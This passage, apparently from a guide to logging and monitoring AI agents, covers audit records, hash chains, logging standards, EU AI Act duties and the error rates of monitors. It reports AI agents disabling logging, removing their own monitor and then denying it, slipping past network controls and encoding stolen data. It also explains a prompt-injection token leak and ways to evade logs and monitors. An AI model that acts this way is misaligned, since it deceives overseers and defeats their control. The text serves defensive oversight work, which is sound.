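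If a gateway records a payment only after it goes through, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment. A record written afterwards also cannot show that anyone checked the payment first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif wants one record of the decision before every action that moves money or changes outside data, and a second record of the result. The extra record is a small burden for payments, but writing two for every file an agent reads would be excessive.

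Many tools for tracking software performance keep only a sample of events. The AI risk company Kovrr tested agent records made with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) traces such tools back to a Google system that kept one record in 1,024. Sampling works for a slow web page because the fault recurs and a later sample will catch it. An unauthorised payment may happen only once, and at that rate a tool has a 99.9% chance of missing it. A customer that reuses a performance tool for agent records should turn sampling off.

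### Four places to collect records

| Where | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The task, each tool call in order, and approvals given in the agent's own window | Whether the action took effect; everything after someone turns recording off |
| At a gateway | Calls that pass through it, the rule applied, and refusals | Calls by another route; commands the agent runs locally |
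| On the machine | Programs started, files opened and network connections | The task; often, whether the agent or its user acted; agents on a supplier's computers |
| At the destination system | The change itself, and whether the account had permission | The task; calls that a gateway had already stopped; the agent's name, if it used someone else's login |

Recording inside the agent gives the fullest account of what it tried to do. Kovrr gave five coding agents the same task, and four recorded both the command they ran and its output. But the record has the same form whether a command is harmless or deletes a live file, because another system decides whether the deletion goes ahead. In February 2026, Orca Security disclosed a weakness in which hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub led GitHub's Copilot agent to leak an access token. Kovrr notes that Copilot's record of that step would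 look like routine coding work.

All five agents also read their recording settings from a place the user controls. If someone switches recording off, the records look the same as if nobody had used the agent. Administrators can now enforce these settings on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, according to the companies' documentation, but Kovrr did not test this. Kovrr also did not test an agent that was trying to hide, but during the July intrusion at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent joined the internal network with an option that disabled logging.

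Records kept by the system the agent acts on are usually the best evidence of what changed, because neither the agent nor its user writes them. But their coverage varies. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in AWS accounts, records every administrative action by default but records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on and pays for it.

Comparing records from two systems can show what one of them missed. If the gateway recorded 60 draft payments on Tuesday and the finance system lists 62 from the same agent, two drafts bypassed the gateway. Finding those two requires both systems to store the same identifier for each request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose passing a shared identifier from the user's software to the agent and then to the service, with each writing its own records.

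For agents that a company builds itself, the natural choice is to keep records at both the gateway and the destination. Coding agents on laptops do much of their work without a gateway, so the company also has to record inside the agent.

### How Elastic records its coding agents

Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent that could run commands and edit files on their laptops. It then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains why endpoint software could not supply one. The agent works under the developer's account, inside programs the developer started. The software records the same command under the same account whether the developer or the agent downloads a package, so after an incident nobody can tell whether a person typed the command or a hijacked model produced it. Kovrr adds that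 a well-configured endpoint product with detailed command records can narrow this gap considerably.

Elastic's solution uses hooks, which are points where the agent program, Cursor, calls another program. For example, before Cursor runs a command, it sends a description of the command to a short script that Elastic wrote. The script returns "allow" and then adds a line to a file on the laptop, recording the user, machine, model, session, command and file path. Elastic's endpoint software sends the file to a central database.

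In the first two months after the May rollout, the company collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Its security staff can now look up which agents opened private-key files last week. They also discovered that the agents were connected to more than 300 outside tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Previously, the company had relied on people remembering to report the servers they used.

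The script gives permission before it writes anything, so if a fault occurs, Elastic loses a log line but the developer can keep working. This setting suits a first rollout to engineers who might otherwise uninstall the tool. For an agent that makes payments, a safer setting is to block the payment if the system cannot write the record. A vendor should offer both settings and tell the customer which one is on.

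Elastic's rollout also shows how recording can fail unnoticed. The deployment tool reported success on every machine, but no records arrived until people restarted Cursor. Developers with administrator rights can still remove the hooks or edit the local file before the endpoint software sends it. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning when an active machine stops sending records. A buyer can test whether a product detects such gaps by switching off recording on one laptop and timing how long the alarm takes.

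### Making tampering visible

An intruder, or an agent with too much access, may edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different code. In a chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it:

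hash stored in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

Sharif also fixes the order and layout of the fields, because two programs that wrote the same record differently would compute different hashes. Here are three records from one run of Maria's agent, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | 14:02:09 | 14:02:12 |
| Agent and person | Invoice agent, copy 7, for Maria | Invoice agent, copy 7, for Maria | Invoice agent, copy 7, for Maria |
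| Tool call and target | Read invoice 4471 | Change bank details of supplier 208 | Draft payment of $3,150 to supplier 208 |
| Rule | May read invoice mailbox | May not change bank details | May draft one payment up to $3,200 |
| Approval | Not needed | Not requested | Needed before release |
| Outcome | Succeeded | Refused | Succeeded |
| Hash of the previous record | None | 4be1 | 90c7 |

Suppose an intruder wants to hide the attempt on the bank details and rewrites record 2 as a harmless lookup. A program that checks the chain would then go through these steps:

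1. It computes the hash of record 1, gets 4be1, and finds the same value in record 2.
2. It computes the hash of the altered record 2 and gets 17fa.
3. It finds 90c7 in record 3, which does not match, and reports that somebody has tampered with the log.

Deleting record 2 fails as well. Record 3 would then follow record 1, whose hash is 4be1 and not 90c7.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also replace the value in record 3, then the one in record 4, and so on to the end, quickly rebuilding the chain. The company must keep copying the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot change, such as a separate account or an outside timestamping service. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a transparency log, a register that only allows additions and issues a receipt for each entry. If a company writes a million records a day and copies the hash every hour, an intruder can still rewrite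 the records added since the last copy, up to about 42,000. Signing each record also helps, as long as the agent does not hold the signing key.

Sharif's format starts a new chain for each session, so deleting an entire session breaks no link. Sharif recommends storing each session's closing hash in a separate system, which would expose the deletion of a finished session but not of one that was still open. A product can cover that case by numbering sessions and registering each one elsewhere when it starts.

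A hash chain with an outside copy of its latest hash proves that nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the records it covers, but not that those records were true or complete. If an agent makes a payment by a route that nobody records, the chain has no broken link or missing number. The same is true after an agent removes its own monitor, as an OpenAI agent did and then denied. Only another source, such as the finance system's own list of payments, can reveal the missing action.

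An agent that writes its own log can build a flawless chain of false records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore keep the record store separate from the agent. They acknowledge that their design still fails if a destination system refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

### The state of common formats

A shared format would let a customer search records from several agents at once and change vendors without losing its history. None of the three main candidates is finished.

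OpenTelemetry is the most practical starting point, because all five agents in Kovrr's test could already produce data for it. The core standard is mature, but its vocabulary for AI is not. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, all with the status "Development". The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

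In Kovrr's test, the share of fields that used the standard AI names ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the agent. A search written for the standard names finds nothing in the records of an agent that uses others, and it gives no error. The standard vocabulary also had no field for human approval. Four of the five agents recorded approvals under names of their own, and Google's Gemini CLI distinguished approval by a person from automatic approval. A product that keeps only the standard fields would discard this information.

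The Agent Audit Trail draft is closer to what a security investigator needs, since it covers refusals, human overrides and hash chains. But it is an individual submission to the IETF, whose tracker listed Sharif's March version with no working group or sign of consensus. The revision of 19 August 2026 added rules on independent recording and on writing records before an agent acts. It expires in February 2027.

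Kuehlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, describe an architecture with four types of record in a draft. For the invoice agent, these would cover Maria's request, the draft payment, any handover to a subagent, and changes in the agent's permissions. The field names are placeholders for specifications that nobody has agreed on yet, and this version of the draft expired on 19 November 2026.

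Until one of these standards is stable, a complete export in a documented format is more useful to a buyer than a vendor's promise to support one of them. The export should include any fields the standards lack.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Maria's invoice agent would normally fall outside both annexes, but an agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Annex III.

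Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, and Article 12 does not require hash chains.

Under Article 26(6), deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 26*). The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum for the logs they control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). If a security vendor stores the logs, the customer should make sure it can obtain them for the whole period.

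None of these duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I systems now start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

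Sharif's August revision still gives the old date. It also places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. A vendor that copies the draft's compliance table into a brochure would be promoting its product with an outdated deadline.

### How much storage the records need

Consider a company with 500 agents that each make 2,000 tool calls a day. With one 4 KB record per call, the arithmetic is:

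500 × 2,000 × 4 KB = 4 GB a day, or 720 GB over 180 days

The records would fit on an ordinary laptop drive, although backups and search indexes could double or triple the space needed. A company subject to the EU's six-month minimum should keep records for more than 180 days, because six months is always at least 181 days. Extending the period from 180 to 190 days would add only 40 GB.

Two thousand calls a day is one every 43 seconds around the clock, which is plausible for an agent that works in the background but high for a personal assistant. Elastic's figures work out to about 200 events per machine per day, and a single tool call can produce more than one event. At 200 records per agent per day, the same company would need 72 GB for 180 days.

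The size of each record matters much more. In Kovrr's test, OpenAI's Codex agent produced 2.7 MB of data about a four-step task, including the full output of commands. If each step was one tool call, that is 675 KB per call, and the company with 500 busy agents would need about 120 TB for 180 days. A vendor should estimate storage from a week of the customer's runs, especially if it charges by volume.

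A company should keep related records for the same length of time. If it keeps its agent logs for six months but its cloud provider's logs for 90 days, it can compare the two only for the most recent 90 days.

### Privacy and lost evidence

Storing everything an agent reads and writes creates a large collection of sensitive material. Prompts may contain customers' details, unpublished financial accounts or an employee's complaint about a manager. Even without prompts, a coding agent's log records in detail how its user works.

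Elastic decided to record commands, file paths and tool names, but not prompts, model responses or file contents. It limited access to the small team that runs the system. Before the full rollout, it told employees what it would collect. Staff asked about unusual cases but did not object to the idea.

Anyone who copies Elastic's design should check what Cursor's original messages contain, because the script stores them alongside the selected fields to capture any new fields from the first day. If an update to Cursor put file contents into those messages, the script could start collecting them without anyone deciding that it should. Reading the documentation is not enough. Kovrr found that GitHub's Copilot CLI sent 407 KB of data, including prompts, over an unencrypted connection, although its documentation said it would disable the export in that case.

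Leaving out content also makes attacks harder to investigate. Elastic accepts that its records show what an agent did but not why. If a forged invoice leads Maria's agent to try to change bank details, a log without the invoice text cannot show where the instruction came from. The company could not search for the same text in other invoices or warn that supplier's other customers.

Redaction, which removes sensitive details from a record, can destroy evidence. If a filter deletes every bank account number, the log shows only that somebody changed a supplier's account number, and an investigator cannot tell a correction from a theft. A better filter replaces each number with a consistent label, so that the investigator can see, for example, the same new account appearing under three suppliers. Passwords and access tokens should never remain readable in a log, but a label can still show which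 credential the agent used.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a strong argument for keeping some original data. The agents had split up and encoded what they took. According to Kovrr, investigators found a handful of stolen secrets on their first pass through the captured data, and about four times as many after they reproduced the encoding. A filter for ordinary passwords would probably have left those encoded secrets in the log, while one that cut off long messages could have made them impossible to recover.

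Sharif is stricter, forbidding raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and storing only their hashes. A hash can confirm that a given invoice is the one the agent read, but it cannot replace a lost invoice. It also protects short values poorly. There are only 320,000 possible amounts up to $3,200.00, so a computer can hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents anyone without the key from guessing values this way.

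Most customers would do better with two stores. The main log holds the fields that investigators always need, plus a keyed hash of the content. The content goes into a separate encrypted store that two people must agree to open. Deleting the content on schedule, or because someone exercises a legal right to erasure, then leaves the hash chain intact. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend a similar separation for records that go to a transparency log.

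Thirty days would be a short time to keep the content. OpenAI issued its security alert about seven weeks after an internal team noticed early signs of trouble, so a 90-day limit is easier to defend. At 60 KB of content per call, the company in the sizing example would need 5.4 TB to store 90 days of content. The product should also let customers suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

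If personal data has reached the main log anyway, Sharif's format replaces the affected record with a "tombstone" that preserves its place and its original hash. But the tombstone's outcome field always reads "success", so erasing the record of a refused attempt also hides the refusal. An intruder could also disguise the removal of evidence as a privacy request. A vendor that uses tombstones should keep the original outcome and require a second person to approve each tombstone.

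Employers will be tempted to use the records for other purposes, such as comparing how hard people work. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. A vendor that adds automated staff rankings to its agent logs could therefore bring its product under the high-risk rules. Once those rules apply, Article 26(7) will require employers to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system.

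## Detecting misbehaviour early without flooding staff with alerts

A company with 500 busy agents can produce a million records a day. Staff can't read them all, so a monitor has to pick out the few runs that a person should review. It can fail by missing a misbehaving agent, or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop reading its alerts. A buyer needs to know how often the monitor misses misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms.

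### How monitors decide

Suppose hidden text in a forged invoice leads Maria's agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. Each kind of monitor would look for different signs of this.

A pattern monitor compares every tool call with a list of fixed text patterns, such as commands that delete whole folders or strings that look like passwords. It is fast, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same input. If it has a pattern for supplier data, it will flag both the email that sends the supplier list to the attacker and the one that sends it to the company's auditor, because the text is identical.

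A policy monitor checks tool calls against explicit rules, such as "no attachments to addresses outside the company". The customer can read and correct these rules, but rules that cover every kind of misbehaviour and still permit ordinary work are hard to write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on recorded runs in which generic rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

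An AI reviewer is a second AI model that checks each step against the task, so it can flag an agent that emails out the supplier list when its task is to pay an invoice. It is slower than a pattern monitor, costs money at every step, and can be misled by the text it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and removed the results of tool calls because hidden instructions usually arrive in them.

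Simpler methods can outperform AI reviewers on some tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of finding agents that report success after failing. With each method limited to flagging 10% of runs, a small statistical model found 72% of the false reports and the best AI reviewer found 13%. Half of the small model's flags were still wrong.

Many products combine these methods. In a cascade, a cheap check settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an AI reviewer.

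### Four numbers that describe a monitor

- **Recall** is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags.
- **The base rate** is the share of all runs in which the agent misbehaves.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

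The numerator of this fraction is the share of all runs that produce a correct alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. Because the base rate depends on the customer's agents, a vendor cannot give one precision figure that holds for every customer.

### The StepShield test

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) set out to measure both whether and when monitors raise the alarm. They collected 127 incident patterns from coding agents they had worked with and from public databases of attacks and AI failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same coding task, but in one of them the agent did something unauthorised at a chosen step. The misbehaviour included stealing data, gaining extra permissions, hijacking computing power, tampering with software packages, destroying data and installing hidden backdoors. Another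 model checked the labels, and security engineers reviewed the runs whose labels it flagged, plus a fifth of the rest. The full dataset has 9,429 runs.

The main results come from 216 runs, half harmless and half misbehaving, based on incident patterns not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor received one step at a time, before that step took effect, and only its first flag in a run counted.

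The timing score was the share of flagged misbehaving runs in which the monitor raised its flag at the first unauthorised step or within the next three. A flag before the first unauthorised step earned no credit, because the agent had not yet done anything wrong.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged in time, out of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
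| 23 categories of explicit policy | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| AI reviewer (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Cascade of patterns and AI reviewer | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have scored 24% on timing, so the fixed patterns did no better than chance. Their first flag came five steps before the misbehaviour on average. The recall figure counts those runs as detected, although the alert pointed to harmless code. An analyst who received such an alert at step 3 would find nothing wrong and might close the case before the agent misbehaved at step 8.

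The cascade did worse than the AI reviewer alone because the patterns settled many cases wrongly before the reviewer saw them. It saved money because only 26% of steps reached the reviewer. At the $0.30 per 1,000 steps that Felicia and colleagues give, reviewing a million tool calls a day would cost $300 a day, and the cascade would save about $220. But it wrongly flagged 48 of the 108 harmless runs, compared with six for the reviewer alone.

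The AI reviewer was also better at catching some types of misbehaviour than others. It flagged all the destructive actions it detected in time, but only 78% of the data thefts and 72% of the cases where an agent gained extra permissions. These percentages are rough because there were about 18 runs of each type.

The same AI reviewer did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its recall was 62% and its false-positive rate was 36.4%, while the false-positive rate of the fixed patterns fell to 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to the harmless runs in the larger set, which came from the same templates they used to develop the patterns. That explains why the patterns did better, but it is less clear why those templates would make the AI reviewer do worse. The AI reviewer had better timing on both sets, so that result is more reliable than the 5.6% figure.

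The test has other limits. Models wrote the runs on request, and the agents misbehaved because a prompt told them to. The runs cover only coding and have between three and 20 steps, whereas real tasks can take hundreds. In the larger set, the AI reviewer's share of timely flags fell from 71% on the shortest runs to 47% on the longest. Newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote and reviewed the runs. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight, but they tested only one set of patterns. A pattern that matches a single forbidden command can still be very accurate. Buyers should remember these limits when a vendor quotes a StepShield score, as Capsule does (discussed further in the section on claims).

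### When an alert is early enough

A flag within three steps can still come too late. A single request deleted the PocketOS database, yet StepShield's measure would give full credit to a monitor that flagged it three steps later. The AI reviewer usually flagged the unauthorised step itself, which would have left time to hold the request.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures timing relative to the harm instead. For each unsafe run, it marks the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. In the supplier-list example, the risk might become visible when the agent opens a list that the invoice does not require. The agent breaks the rules when it attaches the list to a message for an outsider, and the last chance to intervene is just before it sends the message.

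Gu and colleagues trained a monitor to choose between letting the agent continue, asking for clarification and stopping it. During training, asking earned the highest score when the risk was visible but the agent had not yet broken a rule. At the last chance to prevent harm, only stopping the agent earned a positive score. Asking makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user can answer and the work can go on. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses the session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm.

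The researchers then compared 14 monitors on 4,033 runs from five existing benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs with no flag in time | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol as reviewer | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as reviewer | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

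ShieldAgent appears to prevent the most harm, but it does so by flagging nearly two-thirds of harmless runs. This measure of prevention counts any flag raised before the harm as a success, even an unfounded one. StepShield's measure excludes unfounded flags but accepts some raised after the damage, so a vendor should report how many flags were unfounded and how many came too late.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are much newer than the reviewer in StepShield, but they wrongly flagged harmless runs two to three times as often, most likely because the runs they reviewed were harder to judge. A monitor's error rates are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test that produced them.

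### Off-the-shelf guardrail models

A guardrail model's detection rate can depend heavily on the test. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that developers can download to classify text as safe or unsafe, flagged 53% of unsafe runs in time in Gu and colleagues' comparison. In *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), it detected only 2.7% to 5.6% of harmful runs.

Ma and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on its user's computer. They built 742 harmless conversations and 1,512 attack cases, many of which hide a harmful request in normal work or in files the agent reads. They applied two guardrail models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, to agents based on two AI models. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% to 5.2% of harmless runs and detected 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful ones.

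Some of the correct flags also came too late to stop the harm. At its best, Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% of harmful runs, but the share of attacks that succeeded at least once in three attempts fell only from 24.9% to 21.0%. Guardrail models look for harmful text, and an agent that copies a password file may produce no text that looks harmful. A vendor that builds a general guardrail model into its product should test it on agent runs instead of quoting its scores on chat messages.

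All these tests use fixed cases, and detectors do worse against adversaries who adapt to them.

### Why most alerts can be false

Felicia and colleagues calculated that about 60% of the AI reviewer's alerts are correct in a collection where 8.1% of runs misbehave. They call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report far higher failure rates, but those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures. They write that real incidents in production records were too rare to use for testing, which suggests that misbehaviour is much rarer than 8.1% for most customers.

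The table applies the reviewer's 95.4% recall and 5.6% false-positive rate to 100,000 runs.

| Base rate | Misbehaving runs | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 8,100 | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,908 | 5,488 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 10 | 5,599 | 0.2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because almost all runs are harmless in every row. A company with 1,000 runs a day would take 100 days to reach 100,000. At the lowest base rate, it would get 56 false alarms a day and one correct alert about every 10 days. If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, the false alarms alone would take staff more than nine hours a day.

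The 5.6% figure is uncertain because it comes from only six false alarms in 108 harmless runs. The true rate for such runs could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 12%, which would mean roughly 3,000 to 12,000 false alarms.

When misbehaviour is rare, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer as the full formula:

precision ≈ base rate × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is a quick way to compare monitors tested on the same runs. It is 17 for the AI reviewer and 1.1 for the fixed patterns, so a run flagged by the patterns is barely more likely to contain misbehaviour than one picked at random. The ratio also helps identify monitors that raise few false alarms only because they flag almost nothing. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 had a ratio between 3 and 7 despite its low false-positive rate of 0.8%, because it detected so little misbehaviour.

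A different AI model can improve the ratio considerably. When Felicia and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the reviewer, recall fell to 88% but the false-positive rate fell to 0.9%, a ratio of nearly 100. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, still only about 1% of alerts would be correct. The 0.9% is also based on a single false alarm in 108 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

### Reducing the number of alerts

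Giving every flag a second, more careful check can reduce false alarms. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model first checks each risky tool call quickly, leaning towards blocking it. If the call is flagged, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning through the decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second check raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

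Another way is to monitor only the runs that can do serious harm. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the user's current project without calling the AI check, since users can review and undo those edits. A company could similarly review only runs in which an agent can make payments, delete data or send it outside the company. If these make up 5,000 of the 100,000 runs and include eight of the 10 misbehaving ones, the base rate among the reviewed runs is 1 in 625 instead of 1 in 10,000.

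The next table shows both methods applied to the AI reviewer from StepShield, assuming that a second check would change the reviewer's results in the same proportions as Anthropic's did.

| Arrangement | Misbehaving runs flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Precision | Time to check alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on every run | 9.5 | 5,600 | 0.2% | 935 hours |
| Reviewer and second check on every run | 8.5 | 260 | 3% | 45 hours |
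| Reviewer on high-risk runs only | 7.6 | 280 | 3% | 48 hours |
| Reviewer and second check on high-risk runs only | 6.8 | 13 | 34% | 3 hours |

With both methods, staff get about 20 alerts in 100 days, and a third are correct. But about three of the 10 misbehaving runs go unnoticed, including two that nobody monitored. For those two, the company depends on narrow permissions and backups.

These savings could shrink in practice. Harmless runs that move money or delete files look more like misbehaviour than ordinary runs do, so the reviewer may flag more of them. If its error rates on high-risk runs matched those in StepShield's larger set, it would catch five of the eight misbehaving runs and raise about 1,800 false alarms before the second check. Both checks can also miss the same misbehaviour, particularly if they use the same model. A vendor should therefore measure the error rates of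 the two checks together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

Some vendors offer an AI analyst to sort alerts before people see them. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one on ordinary security alerts. It kept 97.1% of the real ones and dismissed 73.4% of the false ones. At that rate, the reviewer's 5,600 false alarms would fall to about 1,500, which is still too many to search through for 10 real cases. According to *SIR-Bench*, experienced human analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real alerts under time pressure. People who check alerts by hand might therefore dismiss one of the 10 real cases, and a vendor's recall figure does not include that loss.

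Alerts tied to specific actions can produce far fewer false alarms than general judgements about an agent's behaviour. *AgentShield* (2026) places decoy tools among an agent's real ones, and a call to a decoy suggests that an attacker has taken control of the agent. Combined with checks on the details of tool calls, the decoys raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. The system detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on agents using GPT-4o mini and all 125 on agents using GPT-5 mini. It would be less effective against an overeager agent that causes harm with its ordinary tools.

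### Error rates from products in use

The monitor in Claude Code checks single actions, so its rate of wrongful blocks is higher when counted per run. If an agent makes 50 tool calls that go through the AI check, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrongful block, 18% of harmless runs will have at least one. This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. If every block stopped the run and called in a person, the same error rate would be a serious nuisance. A vendor should therefore say whether its rates are per action, per message or per run.

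The 17% of dangerous actions that the monitor missed is also a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An outside test built around such unclear permissions had a miss rate of 81%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

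Even an imperfect monitor may do better than a person asked to approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

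Uber uses a different kind of monitor for the agents that serve its customers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that compares each request and each final reply with a list of what the agent is meant to do. In production, it blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

In the researchers' own benchmark, an AI reviewer with only a general description of the agent wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted purposes, which the researchers revised once after studying its errors, that fell to 4.7%. The share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked stayed just under 4%. With a list of forbidden purposes instead, the reviewer wrongly approved 49.0%, because nobody can list every request that falls outside an agent's job.

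A buyer should not expect the same low rates from a monitor that checks agents' actions. Deciding whether a message is relevant to a ride-booking service is easier than deciding whether a deletion is part of a repair. Persona Guardrail also does not inspect the tool calls between the request and the reply, so it could miss an agent that deletes a database and then sends an acceptable message.

Pal and colleagues' way of measuring errors is a good example for other vendors. Checking only the alerts cannot show what the monitor missed, so at Uber a stronger AI model judges a sample of messages without seeing the monitor's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree, along with some where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. This method needs much larger samples when misbehaviour is rare. If it occurs in 1 run in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs would probably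 contain none. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its own monitor misses in real use.

### The figures a vendor should publish

A vendor can fit the essential figures for a detector on one page. The right-hand column fills in that page for StepShield's AI reviewer.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs detected, as a count | 103 of 108 |
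| Harmless runs wrongly flagged, as a count | 6 of 108 |
| Time of the first flag | 92 within three steps of the misbehaviour, about 4 later, and about 7 before the agent had done anything wrong |
| Expected alerts per 100,000 runs at several base rates | At 1 in 10,000, about 10 correct and 5,600 false |
| Results by type of misbehaviour | Timely flags range from 72% for gaining permissions to 100% for destructive actions |
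| Source of the test runs | AI models wrote them; coding tasks only, with three to 20 steps |
| Results on other tests | 62% recall and a 36.4% false-positive rate on 1,278 runs |
| Coverage and delay | Every step, at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 seconds each |
| Version and settings | GPT-4.1-mini, reading the five previous steps |

Vendors should report a monitor's detection rate and false alarms at the same setting. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when coding agents fail at their tasks. On its strict setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. On a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. The strict setting is useful for automatic intervention and the looser one for alerting people. But a brochure that combined "no false alarms" with "catches 85%" would be misleading, because neither setting achieved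 both.

Counts are important because a percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a 12-day live trial in which the monitor raised no alerts, so under rules fixed in advance, no precision figure could be reported. A less careful vendor could have advertised the same trial as "zero false positives". Even the 485 normal runs without a false alarm in *AgentShield* are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000 runs.

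The page also needs a date, because an update to the agent or the monitor's model can change every figure on it (the section on support after the sale covers this).

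## Stopping an agent and limiting the damage

An alert reduces harm only if a person or a program then stops the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown that should have ended the run had failed.

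### Five responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one tool call | That call | The run and any subagents | The task, if the call was legitimate |
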